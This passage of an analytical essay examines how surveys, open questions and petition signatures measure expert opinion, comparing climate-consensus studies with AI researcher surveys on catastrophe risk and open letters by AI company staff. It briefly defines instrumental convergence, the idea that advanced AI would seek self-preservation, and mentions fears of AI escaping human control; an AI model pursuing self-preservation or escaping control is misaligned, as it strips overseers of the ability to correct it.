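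Vickers and colleagues conclude that a percentage means little unless it is compared with others obtained in the same way. If their method finds 93 per cent agreement on the cause of COVID-19, a similar result on another question would count as a solid consensus. They say that anyone who wanted a very high figure for climate change could get one by surveying IPCC authors.

The trial also suggests that people who are reluctant to reply agree less often than those who reply readily. Agreement stood at 95.2 per cent halfway through, after 4,505 answers, and ended at 93.2 per cent, so only about 89 per cent of the 2,302 people who answered later, mostly after a reminder, can have agreed. A survey of astrobiologists by the same method showed a similar decline, from 89.7 per cent after two days to 86.5 per cent at the end. If the scientists who never answered the COVID-19 survey were like the late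 repliers, agreement among everyone invited would be about 91 per cent, slightly below the figure for those who answered.

### What asking repairs

A questionnaire solves the problem of the radar paper, because the paper's author can easily answer a question that the abstract had no reason to address. Everyone answers the same wording, so nobody has to infer a view from a phrase about soil. An anonymous form can also record the views of any dissenters who, as Tol suspected, keep their doubts out of print. Few respondents avoid a question they find easy, as the 4 per cent in Verheggen and colleagues' survey shows.

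But most people invited do not respond. The next table varies only the assumed views of non-respondents, and counts neutral and undecided answers as not agreeing.

| Survey | Gave no answer | Agreement among those who answered | Possible agreement among all invited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doran and Zimmerman | 69% | 82% | 25–94% |
| Verheggen and colleagues, first question | 71% | 65% | 19–90% |
| Myers and colleagues | 75% | 91% | 23–98% |
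| Vickers and colleagues | 66% | 93% | 32–98% |

In the 2013 study, 66 per cent of abstracts took no position. In the surveys, as large a share of scientists gave no view, so the bounds on the share who agree are just as wide.

People ignore survey emails because they are busy, and a busy scientist could hold any view. Among the scientists who replied to Doran and Zimmerman, 82 per cent agreed. Agreement among those who didn't reply would have to be below 36 per cent to bring the figure for everyone invited below half. A gap that large is hard to believe, but a gap of ten points is plausible and would lower the overall figure by about seven points.

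A gap of that size is hard to detect. Verheggen's team compared the respondents' fields of expertise with those of everyone invited and found no sign of a skewed sample. This comparison would show if only physicists had answered, but not if most of those who answered were worried scientists. Vickers and colleagues say that collecting respondents' age and gender has the same limitation, since the difference that matters may be in their politics.

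## Surveys that ask AI researchers for a probability of catastrophe

Verheggen's team let climate scientists answer that they didn't know, and Vickers's team gave them a neutral option. In ESPAI, Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers for a percentage, and nearly everyone who started the survey gave one. So hardly any respondents were counted as having no position, even though some couldn't remember ever having thought about the subject.

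The latest published round dates from October 2023. The team ran another in 2024, and in July 2025 Katja Grace said the results should be out soon, in reply to a forum post asking for newer data (AlexChalk, 2025, *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*). In June 2026 AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey still listed them as "coming soon", so the newest figures in the series appear to be about three years old.

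### From 21,800 names to 2,637 answers

Grace and colleagues collected authors' names from their six venues, which were five conferences and a journal.

| Step | Researchers remaining |
|---|---|
| Name collected | about 21,800 |
| Email address found | 20,066 |
| Address worked | 18,459 |
| Opened the survey | 3,270 |
| Answered at least one question | 2,778 |
| Have a counted answer to an extinction question | 2,637 |

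The team's 15 per cent response rate is 2,778 respondents out of 18,459 people, excluding those whose email bounced. Including them, as AAPOR's rules would allow, lowers the rate to just under 14 per cent.

The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. To test whether payment would raise the response rate, the team offered $50 to 5% of the addresses and nothing to another 5%. The group offered payment replied at a substantially higher rate, so the team extended the offer to everyone. The survey took about 16 minutes, and the team sent at least four reminders.

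Every respondent had to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" (machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers) would one day exist. They then divided 100 per cent across five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". This was the only mandatory question in the survey. Each respondent also saw one of the three extinction questions, which they could leave blank.

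| Question | Answers | Median | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad outcome, if high-level machine intelligence exists | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| The same, from human inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| The same, from AI advances within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

The paper is inconsistent about the threshold in the last column. Its abstract uses "at least" 10 per cent, but a later passage describes the three extinction figures as shares giving more than 10 per cent. The abstract must be right about the 51 per cent, because the median answer was 10 per cent and no more than half of the answers can be above the median.

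The loss-of-control question produced the highest numbers, even though extinction through loss of control is one way for AI to cause extinction and so can't be more likely than extinction from AI in general. Each person saw only one version, so no individual contradicted themselves, and the gap between 47 and 51 per cent is small enough to be chance. But those four points doubled the median from 5 to 10 per cent, because hardly anybody gave an answer in between.

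Many respondents who gave a high probability of catastrophe were optimistic overall. Of all respondents, 68 per cent thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and almost half of these optimists put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5 per cent or more.

### Why so few people left the question blank

Item non-response is not a serious problem for this survey. Only 141 of the 2,778 respondents, or 5 per cent, have no counted answer to an extinction question. AI Impacts found that the median would still be 5 per cent even if everyone who dropped out or skipped the question was among the least concerned. On the most widely asked version, the share giving a probability of at least 10 per cent would be between 45 and 50 per cent whatever the missing people thought.

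By contrast, 22 per cent of the climate scientists in the Dutch survey gave an undetermined answer to its first question. ESPAI had no "I do not know" box, so a researcher with no view had to leave the question blank or enter an answer. That is the likelier explanation for the difference, since AI researchers surely don't know more about human extinction than climate scientists know about greenhouse gases.

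The low drop-out rate is also recent. In 2023, 95 per cent of respondents finished the survey, compared with 73 per cent (536 of 738) in 2022. Between those rounds, the share who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10 per cent chance fell from 48 to 38 per cent. That could be because unworried people were more likely to quit the survey in 2022 than in 2023. It could also reflect a real change of opinion, since ChatGPT and two well-publicised open letters on AI safety came out between the two surveys. The four venues added in 2023 probably don't explain the fall, because their authors gave much the same answers as authors from the original two.

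### The 85 per cent who didn't reply

Unit non-response is a far bigger problem, because the team reached 15,681 people who answered nothing. On the most widely asked version of the question, the share of everyone reached who would give a probability of catastrophe of at least 10 per cent could be anywhere from 7 to 92 per cent.

AI Impacts defends the response rate as normal or better. It cites an analysis of 199 surveys that found a median rate of 26 per cent and predicts about 10 per cent for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. A similar survey of AI researchers in 2025 had a response rate of 4 per cent, but some medical journals expect at least 60 per cent. These comparisons provide little evidence about bias, because the people who replied can differ greatly from those who didn't even when the response rate is typical.

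Grace and colleagues searched public sources for information about 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents to look for differences between the two groups. Industry researchers were 61 per cent as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66 per cent as common. People with at least 1,000 citations were 69 per cent as likely to reply as the average, and people in Asia were 84 per cent as likely.

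These gaps seem to have had little effect on the results. Women expected less extreme outcomes in both directions, but they made up only about a tenth of either group. People who had studied in Asia gave higher probabilities of extinction than others, so the shortage of replies from Asia would have lowered the overall numbers. But the comparison, like the Dutch team's check on fields of expertise, can't show whether the people who replied were unusually worried.

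The vague invitation is a better safeguard, because people can't easily avoid a survey's topic if they haven't been told what it is. Some recipients could still have guessed, since the email gave some of the team's names and affiliations and linked to earlier rounds, which had received a lot of press coverage. In 2022 Grace had sent invitations under different logos, including that of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group known for its warnings about extinction. According to AI Impacts, each combination of logos drew replies from about 8 or 9 per cent of recipients before reminders. Grace says that this wasn't a careful experiment, because she was changing other parts of the email at the same time.

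AI Impacts also argues that if many researchers had avoided the survey because they expected questions about extinction, others should have quit on reaching those questions, and almost nobody did. The 492 people who opened the survey and left without answering could have seen three pages at most, and only the third mentioned extinction. Even if all 492 left because they thought the danger negligible, the share giving a probability of at least 10 per cent would fall only from 47 to 40 per cent.

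That is reassuring only about the people who opened the survey, and 82 per cent of those the team reached never opened it. The $50 weakens any inference from those who opened it to those who didn't, because someone who is ten minutes into a survey and will be paid at the end may tolerate a question that would have kept them from starting.

### Researchers who stayed away

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* covers some of the researchers who did not take the survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined after reading the questions. He thought that many of them came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and objected to having to assume that machines will one day outperform humans at everything, which not every AI researcher accepts.

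Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored the invitation because she doesn't generally answer strangers who ask her to do more work. She guessed that the survey would attract more junior people, who have less email to deal with. The citation figures suggest she was right about who replied, but Grace and colleagues found that seniority had little effect on how people answered. Mitchell also complained that the six venues included none of the conferences devoted to AI ethics. Her objection is to who was invited, so it would apply even if everyone had replied.

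Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He told Scientific American that it encouraged speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen. His answers are in the data, and readers can't tell them apart from those of researchers who stand by theirs.

Some critics also distrust the survey because part of its funding came from backers of effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that takes the risk of extinction from AI very seriously. AI Impacts replies that much of the money goes to paying respondents, and that it would be strange to spend $100,000 on reducing bias if the funders wanted a biased result. That is a fair answer to the charge of rigging, but the results could still be biased if some researchers delete the invitation because of the affiliation.

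Dietterich's refusal is a problem for ESPAI because it had to do with his opinions, and it is very hard to find out how many others refused for similar reasons. In 2024 the team added a link so that people who declined could say why, and twelve out of tens of thousands did. Two of the twelve declined partly to prevent what they thought such surveys lead to, such as campaigns to slow AI down or neglect of more immediate problems. AI Impacts says this could mean that about a tenth of non-respondents stay away because of their views, though it doubts that the number is so high. If a tenth did, and none of them would have given a probability of catastrophe as high as 10 per cent, the share of everyone reached who would give at least that probability would be 43 per cent instead of 47. This assumes that the other nine-tenths think like the respondents, which no one can establish from twelve volunteers'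 answers.

Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom pressed 28 non-respondents for an answer in their 2012–2013 survey of AI experts. Only three replied, so non-response also weakened the check. AI Impacts mentions a more promising idea, which it has not carried out, of offering some people much more than $50 and seeing whether the extra replies differ from the rest.

### How strong the selection would have to be

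It is possible to work out how much a difference in willingness to reply would matter. Call researchers "worried" if they would give at least 10 per cent, and suppose that they make up a share t of the field and are k times as likely to reply as everyone else. Their share of the respondents, r, is then

r = kt / (kt + 1 − t)

and solving for t gives the true share:

t = r / (r + k(1 − r))

Suppose that 40 per cent of respondents are worried and that worried researchers are three times as likely to reply as the rest. Worried researchers would then make up 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 1.8), or 18 per cent, of everyone invited. If the overall response rate were 15 per cent, a third of the worried researchers and 11 per cent of the rest would have replied.

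The next table applies the formula to the lowest and highest shares in the 2023 survey and to the most widely asked extinction question.

| Worried researchers' likelihood of replying, relative to others (k) | If 38% of respondents are worried | If 47% are | If 51% are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as likely | 55% | 64% | 68% |
| Equally likely | 38% | 47% | 51% |
| 1.5 times | 29% | 37% | 41% |
| Twice | 23% | 31% | 34% |
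| Three times | 17% | 23% | 26% |

A factor of three seems too high. The largest demographic gap that Grace and colleagues measured, between industry and the rest, corresponds to a factor of at least about 1.6, and people in industry have obvious reasons to skip a survey that pays $50. For opinion to affect response twice as much, a great many recipients would have had to guess the survey's topic and care about it. A factor of 1.5 is much easier to believe. It would mean that between 29 and 41 per cent of the field would give a probability of at least 10 per cent, which is still a lot of researchers but less than "about half".

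Uneven response rates could more easily overturn claims about a majority. In 2023, 58 per cent of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 per cent chance. The true share would fall below half if researchers with that view were just over 1.4 times as likely to reply as the others (0.58 ÷ 0.42). Response rates differed by more than that between industry researchers and the rest. The claim that the typical AI researcher puts the risk at 5 per cent or more therefore depends on opinion having affected who replied less than employer did.

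In 2019 Baobao Zhang and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on the first ESPAI, put a very similar question to authors from two of the six venues. Grace and colleagues report that 524 of 2,652 people replied (20 per cent) and that the median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 2 per cent. The median was 5 per cent in both the first ESPAI, three years earlier, and the next one, three years later. Because the teams overlapped, the difference is hard to attribute to the organisers' reputation. It may have arisen only because a median moves easily when most people answer in round numbers.

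### The respondents who had hardly thought about it

The best reply to the worry about selection is that respondents who had thought little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median probability of extinction or similar disempowerment as respondents overall, 5 per cent. AI Impacts recalculated the median using only people who chose the lowest two options when the team asked how much thought they had given the subject. Those options were "very little", with the example "I can't remember thinking about this", and "a little", for people with whom it had come up in conversation a few times.

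People who can't remember thinking about a danger are unlikely to have answered a survey out of concern about it, so activists did not produce the median. Few respondents could have been activists anyway, since only 10.3 per cent said they had thought about the subject "a great deal". Even if all of them had given a probability of at least 10 per cent, excluding them would have lowered the share of respondents who did so from 47 to 41 per cent.

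Removing the enthusiasts doesn't correct for the opposite kind of selection, the absence of objectors such as Dietterich, who has clearly thought about the question but isn't in the data. Two groups with the same median could also differ a good deal in how many of their members are worried. The median stayed at 5 per cent between 2022 and 2023, while the share giving at least 10 per cent to an extremely bad outcome fell by ten points.

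A more basic difficulty is that the respondents least likely to have taken part because of their opinions on catastrophic risk are also the least likely to have had an opinion beforehand. They resemble the roboticist who has never considered extinction, except that a survey asked them for a percentage and they gave one.

Her 5 per cent could be a real judgement. She knows how machine-learning systems are built and how often they do things nobody intended, and she can apply that knowledge to a new question, as a doctor can give a rough prognosis for a disease she has never treated. If people who have studied catastrophic risk and people who haven't both answer 5 per cent, they may be drawing on the same knowledge of the technology.

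An answer of 5 percent could equally come from an intelligent person who thinks a catastrophe is unlikely but can't rule it out, and who has to enter a number. She might choose 5 because zero looks arrogant and 20 alarmist. On this reading, the two groups agree because 5 is a convenient number for anyone who is unsure, so their agreement isn't evidence about AI.

Other results from the survey show how much the form of a question can affect the answers. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents for the year by which high-level machine intelligence would have a 50 per cent chance of arriving, and their answers put it 17 years away. Others gave the probability of its arrival by each of several fixed years, and their answers put the 50 per cent point 34 years away. Asking about the automation of every occupation, instead of every task, made the forecast about 70 years later. Experts with settled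 views about their own field would not give answers that vary so much with how the question is asked.

The median probabilities of extinction look steadier, at 5 or 10 per cent whatever the wording. All four questions asked for a percentage, so they don't show whether the answer format affects the results. Ezra Karger and colleagues tested this on college graduates. They showed some of them examples of very unlikely events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for the risk from AI as "1 in X". This group's answers were nearly a million times lower than those of graduates asked in the usual way.

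AI Impacts replies that nobody else seems to have repeated that result, and that it involved members of the public. It also argues that a researcher who thought the chance was one in a million would surely enter 0 or 1, not 5, and that the many respondents who gave 10 per cent or far more can hardly all have meant a tiny number. It adds that people who had thought about the subject a lot gave similar or slightly higher probabilities than people who hadn't, whereas the numbers should fall with experience if 5 per cent were a beginner's mistake.

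The third reply is the strongest, though I would not call it decisive, because a researcher can come up with 20 per cent on the spot as easily as 5 per cent.

The point about experience counts for less because people don't choose at random whether to think about AI risk. Those who find the danger plausible are more likely to keep reading about it than those who find it silly.

Some support comes from a survey that didn't ask for numbers. In 2022 Julian Michael and colleagues asked computational linguists whether it was plausible that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. According to Grace and colleagues, 36 per cent agreed. A preference for the number 5 can't explain that result, but only 327 of the 6,323 people in the target population took part, about 5 per cent.

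Probabilities that AI researchers produce on the spot are still good evidence against the idea that they would dismiss the danger if asked. AI Impacts gives this as a main reason for running the survey. These answers are weak evidence that the researchers had already reached a conclusion, and even weaker evidence that they were worried. Of the 671 respondents asked about other people's concerns over future risks from AI, 55 per cent attributed those concerns largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research.

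### Familiarity and concern

If many respondents were new to the subject, it would help to know how opinions change as people learn more. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, emailed 1,090 people and got 111 responses (10 per cent). Most of those invited had published at NeurIPS, one of the six ESPAI venues. The rest included about 100 doctoral students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts and a group of safety researchers from a Cambridge fellowship. Despite the title, the survey mostly measured familiarity with technical terms and agreement with nine statements, on a five-point scale with a neutral middle.

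Many respondents didn't know the vocabulary of AI safety. A third had either never heard of the alignment problem (the difficulty of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) or had only heard the name. The same was true of 63 per cent for "instrumental convergence", the idea that advanced systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation. (The abstract says that only 21 per cent had heard of the term, which is inconsistent with that figure.) Even so, 77 per cent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But 43 per cent agreed that these risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements.

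The people least familiar with the safety concepts were also the least concerned. Field concludes that communicating the risks should start with explaining the concepts. But concern could just as well lead to familiarity, since people who worry about AI have more reason to read about safety than people who think the worry is absurd. In the climate surveys, agreement also rose with expertise, but that expertise was in climate science itself. Knowing what instrumental convergence means mostly shows that someone has read the safety literature, and the most concerned respondents were slightly less familiar than the others with ordinary machine learning.

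Some of Field's results also come from fewer than 111 people. The percentages for respondents' jobs only work out if 86 people answered that question, which would mean that more than a fifth left it blank. The average scores for safety researchers are consistent with a group of only seven. Their views differed sharply from everyone else's. They firmly disagreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, while the academics' average was close to the neutral point. An academic with no opinion can choose that midpoint on Field's scale, but would have had to pick a percentage in ESPAI, where anyone who picked 10% would have counted among the worried.

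## When silence is inferred from an open question or a missing signature

Grace and colleagues asked every respondent about extinction, whereas a team at University College London (UCL) asked AI researchers to name a worry in their own words. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) report in *What are AI researchers worried about?* that only 3 per cent named existential risk, which they describe as the fear that advanced AI could cause "catastrophic or irreversible harm". Karanam, the team's main reader of the answers, went further in an article headlined *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI? Our survey suggests not*. That conclusion assumes that the other 97 per cent, who named something else, were not worried about extinction.

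The team collected 43,325 articles posted between January 2020 and February 2024 in four AI-related categories of arXiv, an online repository of research papers. The articles had 165,226 authors, and in June 2024 the team emailed a random selection of them. It sent two reminders, offered no payment and closed the survey after a month.

| Step | Researchers | Share of those invited |
|---|---|---|
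| Received an invitation | 99,516 | 100% |
| Started the survey | 7,595 | 7.6% |
| Completed it | 5,318 | 5.3% |
| Included in the analysis | 4,260 | 4.3% |
| Answered the open question | 3,718 | 3.7% |

O'Donovan and colleagues give their response rate as 7.6 per cent, which includes everyone who started. They cite AAPOR's sixth and most generous definition, which counts a partly finished survey as a response. AI Impacts gives 4 per cent, which matches the number of people in the analysis, and criticises the team for excluding 20 per cent of the completed surveys. O'Donovan and colleagues explain only that they analysed people who had finished and clicked "yes" on a consent form. If the other 1,058 had not consented, the team was right to leave them out.

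AI Impacts compares the 4 per cent with ESPAI's 15 per cent, which includes people who didn't finish. If we count only people who reached the end, the response rates are about 14 per cent for ESPAI and 5.3 per cent for the UCL survey. ESPAI's rate is still far higher, perhaps because it paid people. O'Donovan and colleagues accept that people who answer questions like theirs are unlikely to represent AI researchers perfectly.

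### Naming one worry

The question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted the answers by hand into 51 categories, putting each answer into up to three. The published percentages therefore overlap and add up to about 137. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6 per cent), misuse (9.9), misinformation (8.8) and jobs (7.1). The figure for existential risk was 3.4 per cent, or about 126 people, and for the alignment and control of AI it was 4.0 per cent. About 52 people (1.4 per cent) wrote that nothing worried them.

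The 3.4 per cent depends on how the team divided the categories. A separate category for disempowerment (1.0 per cent) includes someone who feared the "eventual disempowerment of humans" as AI became more capable, an outcome that ESPAI grouped with extinction. Another, for unspecified fears about safety (1.6 per cent), includes someone who wrote that "AGI is approaching but we are not ready". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most tasks.) Together with the categories for existential risk and for alignment and control, these two make up 4 to 10 per cent of the answers, depending on how much the categories overlap. Not everyone in them was thinking of a catastrophe, but Karanam acknowledges that the 3 per cent figure "doesn't tell the full story".

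A larger problem is that someone who names misuse has not stated a position on extinction. She may think the risk is negligible, or she may put it at 10 per cent but worry more about something she expects to happen this year. She could even be thinking of misuse that could cause extinction, such as an engineered pandemic, since Karanam found that few people who wrote about misuse described a specific case.

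Other questions in the same survey show that many researchers share worries that few of them named.

| Subject | Named in the open question | When the team asked directly |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality | 3.8% | A large majority worried that AI would harm some people more than others |
| Training data | 1.1% | More than 65% wanted limits on what companies may use |
| Crime | 0.9% (fraud), 1.2% (security) | Cybercrime was among the three harms that respondents selected most often |

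The reasoning in Karanam's headline would also imply that AI researchers aren't concerned about inequality. The wording in the paper's abstract, that only 3 per cent "prioritise existential risks", is more careful, and the data support it. In mid-2024, extinction was the main worry of very few researchers who replied, which is useful to know if newspapers give the impression that researchers think about little else.

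The finding doesn't contradict ESPAI, in which between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents, depending on the question, put the probability of catastrophe at 10 per cent or more. People can take a risk seriously without ranking it first. They can also think that AI's benefits outweigh or at least balance its risks, as 87 per cent of the UCL respondents did. O'Donovan and colleagues describe another survey, by Luye Bao and colleagues, in which 41 per cent of 2,352 AI scientists saw both high risks and high benefits.

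Some respondents who named another worry did reject the idea of an AI takeover. One answer in the malicious-use category first dismisses "super intelligent gone-rogue AI" and then discusses what people do with much less capable systems. The team had no category for dismissing existential risk, so this respondent appears in the results only as someone worried about malicious use. Another 5.1 per cent worried most about hype, including 10 per cent of those who didn't think AGI was inevitable. Karanam may well be right about many of these people, but the published categories can't show how many.

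### Applying the climate rule to the answers

An analyst could treat these answers as Cook and colleagues treated climate abstracts. If naming existential risk counts as endorsement and being worried about nothing counts as rejection, endorsements make up 3.4 ÷ (3.4 + 1.4), or about 71 per cent, of stated positions. An advocate could then announce that 71 per cent of AI researchers with a position are worried about existential risk.

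Reporting that figure would be a mistake. Cook and colleagues' endorsements and rejections were opposite answers to one question, whether humans are causing global warming. The 52 people who wrote "nothing" rejected every worry about AI, which is a much stronger view than rejecting existential risk. Most researchers who think extinction is far-fetched probably worry about something else, such as bias or hype, so the calculation would exclude them. It would also exclude everyone who thinks extinction is a real danger but named another worry.

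The wording of the question also caused much of the silence. An abstract can mention the cause of warming as well as its main finding, but a researcher asked for "one thing" will usually name only one. About 95 per cent of the answers fall outside the two categories used in the calculation, and small changes to those categories greatly alter the result. Ignoring any overlaps, counting alignment and control as endorsement would raise the result to about 84 per cent, while counting hype as rejection would lower it to 34 per cent.

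The people who named something else may or may not be worried about existential risk. A critic of the 71 per cent figure could fairly cite this uncertainty, but it also means the answers can't support Karanam's headline. Without further evidence, the share who regard existential risk as a serious danger could be anywhere from about 3 to 99 per cent.

### Why the UCL team didn't ask for a probability

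O'Donovan and colleagues had good reasons for asking an open question. They object that ESPAI treated its respondents as experts with privileged knowledge of the future, and that asking for a probability excludes other ways of thinking about risk. In their view, such surveys hide the uncertainty and disagreement that are normal in science. They cite research in the sociology of technology suggesting that people closest to a technology tend to be less certain about it than people one step removed.

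They also mention that the organisation behind ESPAI focuses on existential risk. An open question is a good safeguard against surveyors steering people, deliberately or not, towards their own concerns, but it gives the team that sorts the answers more influence over the result. Karanam accepts that "subjective judgment shaped the codes", and the paper gives no measure of how often two readers would have sorted an answer the same way.

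AI Impacts defends asking for guesses by arguing that policymakers have to guess anyway. When a government decides whether to regulate a technology or speed it up, it is guessing how much harm and good the technology will do. AI Impacts would rather base that decision on the guesses of many fairly well-informed people than on those of whoever is in charge, though it treats the numbers as rough estimates.

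Both sides have a point, but only a direct question can measure how many researchers accept that catastrophic risk is substantial. Researchers could answer on a scale from "negligible" to "very serious", with a separate "I don't know", instead of giving a percentage. That would meet most of the UCL team's objections and still get an answer about extinction from everyone who had one.

Rating AI papers the way Cook's volunteers rated climate abstracts would not avoid the problem. A paper on image compression has no more reason to mention extinction than the radar paper had to mention the cause of warming. Implied positions would also be harder to identify. The soil abstract implied a view about the cause of warming, but a paper on making AI systems follow instructions implies none about catastrophe, because its authors may want only a more useful product. Even authors who study dangerous behaviour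 in AI systems rarely need to estimate how likely extinction is.

### What a signature commits a person to

Signature counts provide even less information, because a petition has nowhere to record disagreement. Signing is the only way to state a position on it, so agreement among those who do is always 100 per cent.

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside other dangers to whole societies such as pandemics and nuclear war. Signers accept that the risk is large enough to deserve that priority, but they don't give a probability, so researchers who put the chance at 1 per cent and at 50 per cent could both honestly sign.

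Signers of the 2023 statement didn't have to support any restriction on AI either. *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*, an online guide, contrasts the statement on this point with a letter from earlier that year calling for a pause. Leading researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed the pause letter, but Elon Musk was the only leader of an AI company who did. About two months later the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed the statement on extinction, so their absence from the pause letter didn't mean they saw no danger.

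*Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July 2026, is a longer statement by employees of leading AI companies. Its signers say that these companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that there is "a real risk" of AI advancing "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They add that society may need the option to buy time, and they ask the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing AI development.

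The open letter doesn't mention extinction, and signing it doesn't commit anyone to a slowdown now. Peter Wildeford, a policy specialist who had talked to many of the signers, says "they don’t want a pause", as quoted by Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz says he thinks the organisers were wise to leave out the full extent of the danger, because people could then sign "without having to endorse a particular view of the risks".

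Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute called the wording "softpedaling". He suspected that readers would take "emerging risks" to mean the security failures of current models, while many signers meant a future in which AI replaces humanity. Mowshowitz agreed that the phrase was ambiguous but thought it should be.

The signers' own comments cover much of that range. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that humanity must coordinate to slow the race in order "to survive". His colleague Vie McCoy was "not in favor of stopping". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, also signed and later put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. According to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, another signer, replied to Hubinger that he didn't know his own probability of "literal extinction", but thought humanity would be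 lucky to avoid all the ways AI could go badly. An analyst who needed a percentage from each signer would have to treat Wolfe as silent, even though he is plainly worried.

### Who could have signed, and who didn't

The statement had 1,171 signers at one early count. akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a copy of the list made on the day of publication, lists 1,134 signers, 267 of them anonymous. Almost half of the 1,134 worked for Anthropic.

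To estimate how many people could have signed, Andrew Trask looked up the companies' employees on LinkedIn. Mowshowitz reproduces his figures. The signers made up 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's employees (546 of 5,567), 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's (350 of 10,473) and 1.9 per cent of Google DeepMind's (199 of 10,219), or about 4 per cent across the three companies.

These percentages are rough. Trask seems to have compared signers from anywhere in Google with the staff of Google DeepMind alone, and he left out Meta. The percentages are also a poor measure of how many researchers signed, because the companies employ many people in other jobs, and the signers include a recruiter and an account executive. If a third of the 26,259 employees did research and only they signed, 12.5 per cent of researchers would have signed. Mowshowitz thinks the organisers concentrated on senior people, and that far more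 than 4 per cent of the biggest names signed.

At least 87 per cent of the researchers did not sign, even on that generous assumption. They could have had any of the following reasons.

| Reason for not signing | View of catastrophic risk |
|---|---|
| Had not seen the statement, or had not got round to it | Could be anything |
| Thinks the danger is small | Rejects the claim |
| Sees the danger but opposes the request | Accepts the claim |
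| Sees the danger and finds the text too mild | Accepts it, perhaps more firmly than many signers |
| Fears trouble at work or has signed a confidentiality agreement | Could be anything, but more likely to be worried |
| Has not formed an opinion | None |

At least some names were missing because people signed late. Willison, a software developer who writes a weblog, quotes a total of 1,324, 190 more than on the first day. A count made on 28 July would have included those 190 people among the non-signers. Mowshowitz also mentions critics who oppose the request because they see any groundwork for an international agreement as a step towards tyranny. Some of them may still think that AI is dangerous.

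Fear of consequences is harder to measure. Computer Weekly reported that in June 2024 a group of current and former AI company staff, some of them anonymous, complained in an open letter that "broad confidentiality agreements" stopped them from voicing concerns. Nearly a quarter of the first 1,134 signers of *Pacing the Frontier* withheld their names, even though its request was mild and, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026), both Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed it. Others may not have signed because they didn't trust the promise of anonymity. Anderegg and colleagues warned that climate scientists who had not declared a position were not necessarily undecided, and the same is true of AI staff who did not sign.

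The differences between companies are also hard to interpret. Anthropic employees were about three times as likely to sign as OpenAI employees. Anthropic has long presented itself as the company most concerned with safety, so it may attract people who worry more. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also signed, which may have made his staff more comfortable signing.

### Jacob Coxon and what colleagues say in private

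Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of working on AI models there and at OpenAI. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reproduces a post in which he wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He added that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", but that he heard the same people express fear in private.

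Coxon's record shows that a signature can reveal little about the signer's views. His name is on the July list, under a text that doesn't mention extinction. An analyst with only that text could not have classified his position on extinction, which he announced to millions of people six weeks later.

Several colleagues supported his account. Hubinger called him correct, and Anna Wang, who moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic, described his view as "a common sentiment amongst my peers". *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) also quotes Samuel Marks, who leads a research team at Anthropic, as writing that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If Marks is right, a survey that mostly reaches junior staff would underestimate concern at the company.

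Coxon told Axios that he left Anthropic before any of his shares vested, two months short according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). His case therefore doesn't fit very well with critics' suspicion that AI companies exaggerate the danger to make their products look powerful and raise their valuations. A commentator for Fortune (2026) thought that leaving without the shares protected him from the charge of profiting from what he condemned, but wanted researchers like him to be more specific.

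Coxon named none of the people who had confided in him and didn't say how many there were, so nobody can work out what share of the staff they represent. Most of his evidence is also about people who tone down their views when they speak to the press, and engineers who never speak publicly may think differently. His testimony is a good reason not to treat public silence as disagreement, but it doesn't justify treating it as agreement.

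Official documents may be toned down too. Anthropic published a prospectus in October 2026 for its planned share sale. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found that the prospectus mentioned existential risk only briefly and played down the danger "quite a lot". A company selling shares has reasons to sound normal, so its prospectus is poor evidence of what its staff believe.

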